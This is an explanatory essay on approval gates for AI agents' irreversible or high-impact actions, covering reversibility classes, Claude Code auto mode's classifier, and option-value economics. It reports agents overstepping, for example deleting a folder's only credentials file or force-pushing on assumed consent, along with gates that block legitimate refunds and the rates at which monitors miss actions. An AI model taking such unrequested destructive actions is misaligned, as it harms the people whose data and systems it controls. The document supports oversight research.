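# Governing Only Irreversible or High-Impact AI Actions: Scope and Trade-offs

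## What is a regime limited to irreversible or high-impact actions?

Artificial intelligence systems increasingly act on people's behalf by paying bills, sending messages and changing records. One way to govern them is to review only the small set of actions that are irreversible or high-impact, and to let everything else go ahead. An action is irreversible if the people it affects cannot undo its effects in time and with acceptable expense and effort. An action is high-impact if it could cause large harm when it is wrong, whether or not it is reversible. A bank transfer to a fraudster is usually irreversible. Taking a hospital's booking system offline for a morning is high-impact, even though someone can switch it back on.

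Such regimes exist as settings in coding assistants, as company policies and as official guidance. For instance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends human approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions.

### Agents, tool calls and approval gates

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, describes agent systems as "capable of taking autonomous actions that impact real-world systems or environments" (quoted in Mondaq's *Managing Agentic AI In Real‑World Use*).

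Each use of a tool is a tool call, the smallest action that companies usually log or review. The model writes a structured request that names an operation and gives its details, such as "pay" with an account number and an amount. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, either stops the request or passes it to an outside service (a bank, a mail server, a database), which carries it out. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, insist on keeping these layers apart because a model's authority to act may not match its ability to reason, and even a weak model can hold broad credentials.

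An approval gate is a point where the harness holds an action until a person or an automated check allows it. The gate works best when it is part of the harness rather than just an instruction to the model. IMDA recommends this in its guidance on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

Human oversight is a broader term. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed for it, but the term covers different jobs. Zhu and Cai point out that a person may set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity, inspect the finished work or investigate an accident. Someone who approved the plan cannot catch a wrong account number in a later call, and someone who sees all of several hundred calls may miss the one that mattered. A gate on selected actions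 gives a person one of these jobs, which is to confirm a particular step just before it happens.

A hypothetical company's accounts agent takes 1,000 actions in a working day. It opens invoices, looks up purchase orders, matches the two, makes ledger entries and drafts reports. Eight of its actions are irreversible: five payments, two messages to outsiders and one permanent deletion.

### Scope rule, duty and default

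The regime has three parts. A scope rule determines which actions are subject to review (the covered set). A duty applies to each action in that set, and all other actions may proceed by default.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a scope rule in one line. The agent must stop and ask a person when

$$p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

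Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance that the action succeeds, $\tau_{\text{conf}}$ is the lowest acceptable chance, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$ is a list of irreversible actions, and $B_{\text{auto}}$ is the amount the agent may spend alone. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so any one condition is enough. The confidence condition concerns the agent's competence and could stop a harmless file edit. A regime limited to irreversible or high-impact actions needs only the other two conditions, a list and a threshold (the amount, severity or score at which an action is covered).

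Because the rule uses "or" and the guide counts purchases as irreversible, every purchase goes to a person, however small, and the spending limit matters only for costs outside the list. A company that wants small payments to go through without a person has to take payments off the list and rely on the spending limit. In the accounts example, the rule covers all five payments, whatever their size.

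The duty is what someone must do about a covered action. The most common duty in the literature on agents is to get approval beforehand. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide agent controls, requires it for steps such as permanently blocking a bank account or restarting a safety-critical industrial process. A stricter duty requires a second person. Under the same Article 14 of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Other duties are a written assessment before the action and a report after it. A report comes too late to prevent the harm from an irreversible action, but it can help prevent the next mistake.

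Real schemes tend to combine different duties. In a banking example from *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), the agent carries out reversible, low-stakes actions alone, staff check the middle cases afterwards, a person validates anything above a threshold, and some actions are off limits to the agent. The paper leaves the threshold values to future work, which is fairly typical of this literature, where the structure of such schemes is much better developed than the numbers.

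Two designs that cover the same actions can behave very differently if they have different defaults for actions that match no rule. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a gate with three stages: deny rules block dangerous actions, allow rules automatically approve low-risk ones, and a person reviews anything that matches neither. An action that nobody foresaw therefore gets reviewed, whereas a rule that holds only the actions on a list would let it proceed.

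If the company connects its accounts agent to a new tool that can change suppliers' bank details and nobody updates the list, the gate that Huang and Zhou describe would stop the first such change, but the simple list would let it through. IMDA advises denying an action by default when no approval policy covers it or when the human supervisors are unreachable. That default is compatible with a narrow regime as long as "the rest" means actions that someone has already reviewed and classed as ordinary.

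The argument for letting those ordinary actions proceed draws on how organisations already work. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) observes that institutions delegate by ratifying rules and not by approving each act under them. A purchasing clerk with a signed limit does not ask before every order of paper. The same work proposes a sliding version for agents, in which an action $a$ may go ahead if

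$$\Pr[a \text{ satisfies the rules}] \ge \alpha(R(a))$$

where $R(a)$ scores the severity of the action and $\alpha$ never falls as severity rises. "The rules" bundle four conditions, on the meaning of the request, the evidence for it, the procedure and the institution's authority. The narrow regime is an extreme case of this formula. Set $\alpha$ to 0 for ordinary actions and above 1 for covered ones: every ordinary action then passes, and no covered action passes without a person, however sure the system is.

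### Reviewing everything, reviewing nothing, approving once

IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement: a person approves every action, approves significant steps, approves only critical steps, or merely observes. A regime limited to irreversible or high-impact actions is close to the third. IMDA's examples of critical steps are deleting a database and making a payment above a set amount.

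Reviewing every action of the accounts agent would mean 1,000 decisions a day, or about one every 29 seconds for eight hours. Zhu and Cai note that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegating, and IMDA calls continuous oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Reviewing everything also risks approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. Huang and Zhou present the gate as an answer to a dilemma in which people click "approve" by reflex if there are too many prompts, and the agent can do irreversible damage if there are too few.

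If no actions are reviewed beforehand, people can still audit the log. The narrow regime handles 992 of the agent's daily actions the same way. But without prior review of the other eight, people would find a wrong payment only after the money had gone.

The remaining alternative is to examine a system once, before release, and then let it run. Product safety law works roughly like this, and so does the EU AI Act's conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt argue in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that this approach assumes the assessor can define the system's boundaries at deployment and that its risks will stay fairly stable afterwards. They argue that both assumptions are harder to sustain for agents. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its AI model Claude run a vending machine. The first attempt lost money, but an improved version did substantially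 better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5. An examiner who had seen only the improved run in Anthropic's offices would have had little warning of these losses.

Prior assessment is still useful, and a company can combine it with gates. Dayos, a business software firm whose case IMDA reports, scored every type of internal IT ticket before launch on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. These restrictions are much broader than those in the accounts example,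 where more than 99% of actions run without a gate.

### Action, use, model or developer

A scope rule can apply to a use of AI, a model or a developer instead of a single action. Most laws labeled "high-risk" or "catastrophic-risk" apply to one of these three.

| Unit | What the rule must recognise | When someone applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | This payment, message or deletion | At each tool call |
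| Use | A purpose, such as hiring or exam marking | When a system enters that use |
| Model | A capability, or the computing power spent on training | When a model nears release |
| Developer | A company's size or spending | When a company crosses the line |

The EU AI Act uses both a system's use and the type of model to decide what to regulate. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product or because its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, including education and the administration of justice. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. The Act calls these "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* warns that this term is not a synonym for "dual-use foundation models", the term used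 in a US executive order. Some model rules use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, doubts that compute alone will remain an adequate measure for long, since new methods may need less of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would regulate large developers instead of basing rules on models or uses.

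Narrow rules for different units raise some different problems, so evidence about one unit only partly applies to another. Any threshold raises the question of what lies just below it. But a regulator might apply a model rule to a few dozen models, with months for each, while a clerk applies an action rule several times a day, with a minute or two for each decision, so approval fatigue is a serious problem for the clerk and hardly affects the regulator.

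The clerk sees the payee and the amount, while whoever assesses the model before release sees its general abilities but cannot know which credentials a company will later give it. A use-based rule can cover every step a hiring agent takes, even opening a file, while leaving out an accounts agent's largest payment.

The units can also nest, as when a law scoped by use contains a rule for individual actions. Article 14's two-person check applies only within a high-risk use, but there it applies to each identification. Evidence about gates on actions is therefore relevant to that check.

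### One payment and one draft report

A supplier sends the company an invoice for $4,200. Under the narrow regime the payment goes as follows.

1. The agent reads the invoice, finds the matching purchase order and issues a tool call to pay $4,200 to the supplier's account.
2. The harness compares the call with the scope rule. Payments are on the list, so it holds the call. No money has moved.
3. The gate sends a request to an approver in the accounts department. IMDA advises keeping such requests short and making the risk clear, so this one shows the payee, the amount, the purchase order and a warning if the bank details are new.
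4. The approver answers, or fails to. In the *UPA* design an approval lets the payment continue and a rejection ends it. If time runs out, the system either ends the payment or keeps holding it, as the company has chosen. Meanwhile the agent can get on with other invoices.
5. After approval the harness releases the call, the bank makes the transfer, and the log records the call and the approver's name.

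The agent must ask for approval before it pays. If it pays first and asks afterwards, then in Zhu and Cai's terms the approver has received a notification and has no control. The gate also has to detect payments, which is easy when the agent makes a structured call named "pay" and much harder when it operates the bank's website with mouse clicks. This is why Zhu and Cai want the same controls on both routes.

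The same afternoon, a manager asks for a draft report on the month's spending. The agent makes forty calls to read the ledger and one to save a file in the team's folder. None of these 41 calls is on the list, so the harness passes each one through immediately and logs it. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a working system for scientific computing, similarly requires no approval for reading or for edits inside the user's own project folders. It does require approval for writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to a settings file could alter the agent's own permissions. The accounts department would be wise to copy that exception, even though file edits are very easy to reverse.

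The draft counts one supplier twice. The manager notices on Thursday and corrects it in a few minutes. If she had instead told the agent to send the report to the company's lender, the gate would have held the message because it was going to an outsider. The approver would then have seen an email with an attachment and had to decide how far back to check figures that came from 41 calls nobody had reviewed.

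## Which actions count as irreversible or high-impact?

The accounts agent's gate holds payments, messages to outsiders and permanent deletions because the company listed them as irreversible. But banks sometimes recall payments, and IT departments sometimes recover deleted files from backups. Whether an action is irreversible depends on who tries to undo it, how soon they notice it, what it costs them and whether the remedy helps the person the action harmed.

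### What it takes to undo an action

*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents whose instructions can change while they work, gives a strict test. An action $a$ is reversible if another action $a^{-1}$ exists such that

$$\text{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \text{exec}(a) \equiv \text{id}$$

Doing $a$ and then its inverse $a^{-1}$ leaves the world as it was. If an action has no exact inverse, a later action may still compensate for it, meaning that it leaves things in an acceptable state. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate software through its screens, gives examples. Unticking a box on an unsubmitted form exactly reverses ticking it. Sending a cancellation message after a mistaken notice only compensates, since people may already have read the notice. A completed financial settlement can be neither reversed nor compensated for.

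Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, list three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state. Whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to restore the state without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. For example, an audit log containing a customer's old address meets the first condition, but an agent without permission to edit addresses does not meet the second. They use these conditions to define five classes, each with a suggested rule.

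| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Act |
| R1, restorable | All three conditions hold | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time |
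| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act alone |

Authority matters because some mistakes also remove the access needed to fix them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) compares restarting a service with rotating credentials, which means replacing the passwords or keys that programs use to log in. A second restart can often reverse the first, but a bad rotation cuts off every program that still has the old key and may lock out the operators who would have fixed it.

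Actions become harder to undo safely over time, partly because other people keep working. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with a file that an agent had edited and a colleague had then edited in a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before either edit erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the saved copy with both edits removed only the agent's change, but it left the file unchanged when the two edits touched the same line. The same problem occurred in a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone had added in the meantime.

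*Revisable by Design* also counts an action as irreversible if compensation exists but "its cost is prohibitive". By this definition, a small mistaken payment can be less reversible than a large one. If a bank charges $30 to trace and recall a transfer, it is worth recalling a mistaken payment of $4,200 but not one of $20, which is therefore final in practice.

Undoing an action may not restore the person it harmed. Waghmare and Sufi assess an action from the position of the "principal", the actor whose authority and recovery tools are at issue. The principal is often the agent or the company running it, while the harm may fall on someone else. If an agent charges a customer twice and refunds her a week later, the company's books are correct again, but her rent payment may have bounced in the meantime. A company that considers only whether it can reverse the double charge will put it in too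 mild a class. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a compensable action can do serious harm before the compensation arrives, and they do not offer their classes as a replacement for judging severity.

### Reversibility and size of harm

Huang and Zhou classify actions on two separate dimensions, reversibility and impact. Crossing the two gives four kinds of action.

| | Small harm if wrong | Large harm if wrong |
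|---|---|---|
| **Can be undone** | Renaming a file in a team folder | Making a large payment that the bank can still recall |
| **Cannot be undone** | Sending a supplier a thank-you email with a typo | Publishing a secret, such as a database password |

Nearly everyone would agree that an AI should need human approval to publish a secret but not to rename a file. Regimes differ on actions that are irreversible but low-impact, or high-impact but reversible.

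A rule that covers every irreversible action would cover even a thank-you email to a supplier, because the sender can't take it back once the supplier has read it. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in class R4, along with publishing a password. They labelled 536 tools that agents can connect to and found that 203 of them change something. Of those 203, they put 115, or 57%, in R4. These are draft labels, and they cover which tools exist, not how often agents use them, but they suggest that a rule based on irreversibility alone would cover a large share of the actions that have any effect.

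A rule based only on reversibility would let the large payment through, even though the recall might fail and the company might miss its payroll while it waits. The natural fix is to use two thresholds for harm, a low one for irreversible actions and a higher one for reversible ones. The typo would then pass but the password would not, and a person would review any payment large enough to threaten payroll, even if the bank promises it can be recalled.

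Some organisations combine reversibility and impact into one score. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale from 0 to 10 that the company used to grade past sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A single number makes it easy to set a cutoff, but an approver can't tell from a 7 whether the harm is severe but reversible or smaller but permanent.

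### Cases where context decides

Deleting a file is usually an ordinary action, but it is irreversible when the file is the only copy. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave coding agents a casual request to tidy up a folder of five files. Two were rubbish, two belonged to the project, and the fifth, ".env.old", held the only copy of the login details for a live database and an outside service. The right response was to delete the rubbish and ask about the rest. Three of the four agents in their illustration also deleted the login details. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 with the shorter prompt, deleted everything in the folder.

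The same command removed the rubbish and the credentials, so a rule based only on the command cannot distinguish the two deletions. Whether deleting the credentials is irreversible also depends on what counts as the loss. Nobody can recover the file, but the loss of database access may be compensable, because an administrator may be able to issue new credentials, although every program that used the old ones would then need updating. Treating the deletion as irreversible is better for a scope rule, because the agent cannot know whether such an administrator exists or is available.

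Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials of 500 scenarios like this one, in which an agent could finish a harmless task without overstepping. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a framework that asks before continuing. The trials ran with permission checks switched off, and every scenario contained a trap, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents overstep in daily use. The automatic scoring was also somewhat too strict. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those flagged as overstepping were fine.

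Reading confidential records is a different problem because a read changes nothing. It would normally fall in R0, and *Revisable by Design* treats what an agent has learned as data that someone can always cut from its context. Qu and colleagues nevertheless count an unauthorised read as overstepping if it touches a sensitive place, such as a folder of login keys. Each position is reasonable for a different harm. If the worry is that the information will leave the company, the irreversible step is the later message that sends it out, and the gate can go there. But clearing an agent's context does not undo the intrusion of opening an employee's medical file, so preventing that harm requires including the read itself in the covered set.

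Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule for calls that could send data out. Once a session has read data, the rule moves any such call into R4 unless the company has approved the destination. In replays of recorded test runs, it would have held the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, compared with 18 under a rule that separated only reading from writing. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, it would have made 1,904 requests for approval, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. All 11 extra catches depended on treating web retrieval as a possible way for data to leave.

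A code push uploads changes to a shared repository, and its impact depends almost entirely on the destination. Qu and colleagues treat a push to a feature branch (a side copy for work in progress) as normal and an unrequested push to the main branch as overstepping, because everyone else builds on the main branch. Pushing a team's private code to a public repository leaks it, and deleting it afterwards does not remove the copies that strangers have made. Anthropic reports that, since August 2026, auto mode has checked before allowing a push whether the destination is public, private or trusted, which the command's name does not show.

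### Lists, thresholds and case-by-case judgement

A scope rule has to turn all these considerations into a decision within seconds. The simplest form is a fixed list of actions that need approval. *PegasusAI Studio*, the scientific computing system described earlier, always requires approval before an agent submits a workflow, even for users who have turned off confirmation for routine commands. A rule like this applies the same way however busy people are, and nobody has to interpret the situation.

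Lists misclassify some actions because they go by the action's name, while reversibility depends on the circumstances. In one experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent closed a browser tab with unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Any single rule for "close tab" would be too strict in some of these cases or too lax in others. Huang and Zhou write that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is a burden to maintain.

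People also disagree about what belongs on the list. Many tool makers give their tools labels such as "read-only" or "destructive" under a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Waghmare and Sufi labeled 481 tools themselves and disagreed with the makers on 118. For 61 of those, the difference would decide whether the agent had to ask for approval. Only the makers' labels would have required approval for 41 of them, and only the researchers' labels would have required it for the other 20. Neither set is a reliable standard. When Sufi later rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, only 75 ratings matched the researchers' draft labels, and 67 of the rest were stricter.

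A numerical threshold can replace the list. The familiar one is an amount of money, which is easy to check but ignores everything else about the action. A $5,000 limit would let the accounts agent's $4,200 invoice through even if a fraudster had just changed the supplier's bank details.

Researchers have also tried to put a number on reversibility itself. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, score a proposed action by searching for the steps $u$ that would undo it, and take the weakest step in that sequence $\pi$:

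$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

A step that exactly reverses the action scores close to 1. A step that compensates with some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w$ is the confidence of the person who wrote the entry and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the weight of the loss. An irreversible effect scores 0. The gate blocks anything below 0.80. With full confidence, a booking that the agent can cancel at a loss of 0.10 scores 0.90 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.25 scores 0.75 and is blocked.

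The effect of a given cutoff depends on the business. In a log of simulated customer-service decisions, raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.70 cut the share of airline decisions with at least one acceptable option from 100% to 36.6%. In retail, the share stayed at 100% up to a cutoff of 0.85, then fell to 48.9% at 0.90. A company that applied an airline's cutoff of 0.80 to a shop would therefore get a much less restrictive policy.

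The gate also blocked actions that customers are usually entitled to request. The retail rules gave returns and exchanges of delivered goods a score of 0 because they have effects outside the system, and the gate blocked one model's attempts to process them 253 times. Across six models and three businesses, the gate improved task results in only 8 of 18 combinations. In one airline test, a version that refused almost every change did about as well as the full scoring system. These results show that a precise reversibility score is a poor guide to whether an action is wanted, but the benchmark measured completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so it cannot show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

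In case-by-case judgement, a person or an AI model looks at each proposed action in its setting and decides whether it counts as irreversible or high-impact. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 50 operations, each presented in two situations where it was permitted and two where it was forbidden. A refund, for example, is permitted while the agent has authority to issue refunds and forbidden after someone withdraws that authority. A list of dangerous operations could do no better than chance on this test, because it would give the same answer in all four situations.

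Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. Three others each approved 6 to 17 of the 80 forbidden operations and refused 8 to 15 of the 80 permitted ones. A filter designed to detect harmful content allowed 72 of the forbidden operations, presumably because operations such as refunds don't look harmful. On a separate set of 1,215 access requests, the best model wrongly approved one. Requiring a second model to agree prevented that error, but the pair rejected 171 legitimate requests.

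Jing and colleagues also found that some apparent caution was malfunction. When they asked a small reviewer model to set out its reasoning in a fixed format, it failed to return a usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases, depending on the run. The system blocked the action each time this happened, so counting only blocked actions would have made the reviewer look very safe.

### How Claude Code's auto mode draws the line

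Claude Code's auto mode combines lists with case-by-case judgement, and Anthropic has published error rates for it, which is rare. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026. An automated check replaces the human approver, and a proposed action can pass in one of three ways.

1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search, are on a fixed allowlist. Users can add narrow rules of their own, but auto mode suspends known rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".
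2. The agent may write and edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers can review those changes through version control, the system that stores earlier versions of their code.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

Free editing inside the project is allowed because the edits are judged reversible, but that holds only for files that version control tracks. Programmers commonly keep credentials files out of version control to avoid publishing them by accident, so a file like ".env.old" could be inside the project and have no earlier version to restore.

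The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action. It has more than twenty default rules for what to block, covering destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. These rules cover much more than irreversible actions. For example, switching off a log is easy to reverse, but it makes later harm harder to notice.

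The rules also allow an action that would normally be blocked if the user clearly asked for it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. A person steps in after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls by its own employees, the fast filter alone would have stopped 8.5% of harmless actions (false positives). Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, or about 40 calls. But on real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, the full system let through 17% (false negatives), up from 6.6% with the filter alone.

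The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, of which the system missed about nine, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The false positive rate is much more certain than the miss rate, which is the figure that matters for safety.

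In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it took a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Better definitions of irreversibility would not have prevented these errors, because the classifier had already put the actions in the right category. A rule that sent every force-push to a person would have prevented them, but it would also have interrupted users who really had asked for one.

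Clearer instructions can reduce overstepping, though the size of the effect is uncertain. When Qu and colleagues removed a paragraph that stated what the user had agreed to, one model's rate of overstepping in Claude Code rose from 0% to 17.1% on 76 hand-picked scenarios. In their broader benchmark, the difference for the same model was only 2.6 percentage points.

By August 2026, Anthropic had designed the auto mode classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even with the user's consent. A user who wants this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also checks for unsaved work before commands that could discard it. In the same post, Anthropic reports that auto mode caught more planted dangerous commands than paid human testers did, and that the miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The company warns against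 applying these miss rates to real traffic, so they do not update the 17%.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found far more misses than Anthropic reported, partly because auto mode never checks some edits. The paper attributes the gap to a different workload and does not claim to contradict Anthropic's figure.

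According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is the default in Claude Code on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

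## Why single these actions out?

Economists worked out the main reasons for treating irreversible actions differently decades before AI agents existed. One reason is that waiting can bring information, which can't help someone who has already done something permanent. Another is that the law can remedy some harms afterwards by making whoever caused them pay, but for other harms the payment is inadequate or never made. Each reason holds only under conditions that many of an agent's actions do not meet.

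### What waiting is worth

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's computers proposes to delete an old database. Deleting it now would save $2,000 in running costs this month. The company isn't sure whether its billing system still uses the database, but its engineers will find out by the end of the month. There is a 60% chance that nothing uses it, in which case deletion saves another $10,000. There is a 40% chance that billing depends on it, in which case deletion costs the company $12,000 in bills it can no longer send.

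In thousands of dollars, deleting now is worth on average

$$2 + 0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 12 = 3.2$$

This is more than zero, so an agent that checked only the average return from deletion would go ahead. If the company waits for the engineers and deletes only on good news, it gives up the first $2,000 but avoids the risk of losing $12,000. Waiting is worth an average of 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000.

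Now suppose the agent can switch the database off today and restore it in full for free if the news is bad. The company then saves $2,000 either way and never suffers the loss, so acting now is worth 8.

| | Good news (60%) | Bad news (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete now, permanently | 12 | −10 | 3.2 |
| Wait, then delete only on good news | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Switch off now, restore free if needed | 12 | 2 | 8 |

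The odds are the same in all three rows. Being able to restore the database is enough to change the best decision from waiting to acting immediately.

Arrow and Fisher (1974) made this argument about the natural environment in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a redwood forest that the authorities can either keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. If the authorities don't yet know what the forest is worth but expect to find out, they should count the loss of that choice against logging.

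Economists call this cost "option value." In the database example it is $4,800. If the company waited a month without learning anything, the odds would be the same as before, and deleting then would be worth only 0.6 × $10,000 − 0.4 × $12,000 = $1,200. The engineers' news raises the value of waiting to $6,000, and a permanent deletion today gives up the difference. The calculation doesn't assume the company is risk-averse, since it weighs a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained.

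For the accounts agent, a phone call can often provide the relevant information. If a supplier's bank details have just changed, an approval gate gives someone time to ring the supplier on a known number before the payment goes out.

The last row of the table shows why ordinary actions should proceed. When the company can restore the database for free, acting now is worth $2,000 more than waiting, whatever the odds of bad news. *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* states more generally that uncertainty does not affect when to make a business investment if the investor can reverse it.

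### When waiting is worth it

The example generalises to a short rule. Let $b$ be what the company loses by waiting, $p$ the chance of bad news, $L$ the loss if the company has to live with a mistake, and $c$ the cost of undoing it. After bad news, the company will choose the cheaper of undoing the mistake and living with it. Waiting is therefore better when

$$p \times \min(c, L) > b$$

For the permanent deletion, 0.4 × $12,000 is $4,800, more than $2,000, so the company should wait. If restoring the database cost $3,000, the left side would be $1,200 and the company should switch it off now. The decision changes when restoration costs $5,000. The $10,000 saving does not appear in the rule because the company gets it in either case.

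Sunstein quotes three conditions from Fisher's later work: uncertainty about future costs and benefits, a prospect of reducing that uncertainty over time, and at least one alternative that is irreversible. An agent's action can fail any of these conditions. If the engineers have already checked most of the company's programs and the chance of bad news is below about 17%, the agent should delete the database today, even though deletion is permanent. Stewart argues in *Environmental Regulatory Decision making under Uncertainty* that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution, but that regulators should consider public aversion to large harms and the value of getting more information first.

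The information also has to arrive during the wait. If the engineers learn nothing in a month, waiting is worth 1.2 and deleting now is worth 3.2. Sometimes the only way to find out whether an action is safe is to try it. It then makes sense to try it on a copy or a small sample, where the agent can reverse it.

The engineers can also be wrong. If they are right with probability $r$, whichever verdict they give, then waiting for their verdict and following it is worth $10.8r - 4.8$. This beats deleting immediately only if they are right more than about 74% of the time. A distracted reviewer may be right less often than that, in which case holding the action for review causes a delay and leaves the company with a worse result than letting the agent proceed.

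Finally, the case for delay depends on what the delay costs. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) argues that a business should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. In the database example, the information is worth $4,800. If keeping the old database running cost $5,000 a month, the company should delete it now and accept the risk.

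Later work showed that the original result is less general than it looks. The database example has only two choices, delete or keep, and treats money as equally valuable in every month. The problem is harder when someone chooses an amount, such as how much of a forest to log, and cares how the gains are spread over time. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a sufficient condition for the prospect of learning to favour flexibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognised, but that it fails when people have a low "elasticity of intertemporal substitution", meaning that they strongly prefer steady consumption from year to year. Such people expect better information to make them better off later, so they may use up more of the resource now.

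Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, studied a product that may cause damage later, while science gradually reveals how much. Whether the prospect of better science justifies earlier prevention again depends on people's attitudes to risk. Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, therefore give conditions under which precaution is efficient and do not claim that it always is.

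These exceptions matter most for decisions about amounts, such as how quickly a company should hand work over to agents. They matter much less for a single payment, which is a yes-or-no choice about a sum that is small compared with the company's income.

### Harms that compensation can't put right

In the database example, the company deciding whether to wait would itself lose the $12,000, so it has a good reason to set up a gate even if no law requires one. If the loss fell on its customers, it would have much less reason to wait unless it expected to compensate them.

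Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, asks when society can rely on such payments and when it should regulate safety in advance. He compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the wrongdoer could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident, while many hazards to health and the environment need regulation.

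Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the mathematics. A party spends $x$ on care, which lowers the probability $p(x)$ of an accident that would do harm $h$. Society wants the party to choose the $x$ that minimises the total of care and expected harm:

$$x + p(x)h$$

But the party has assets of only $y$, and victims sue with probability $q$. It therefore minimises what it expects to pay:

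$$x + p(x)\,q\min\{h, y\}$$

Whenever $q$ is below 1 or the harm exceeds the party's assets, the party spends too little on care.

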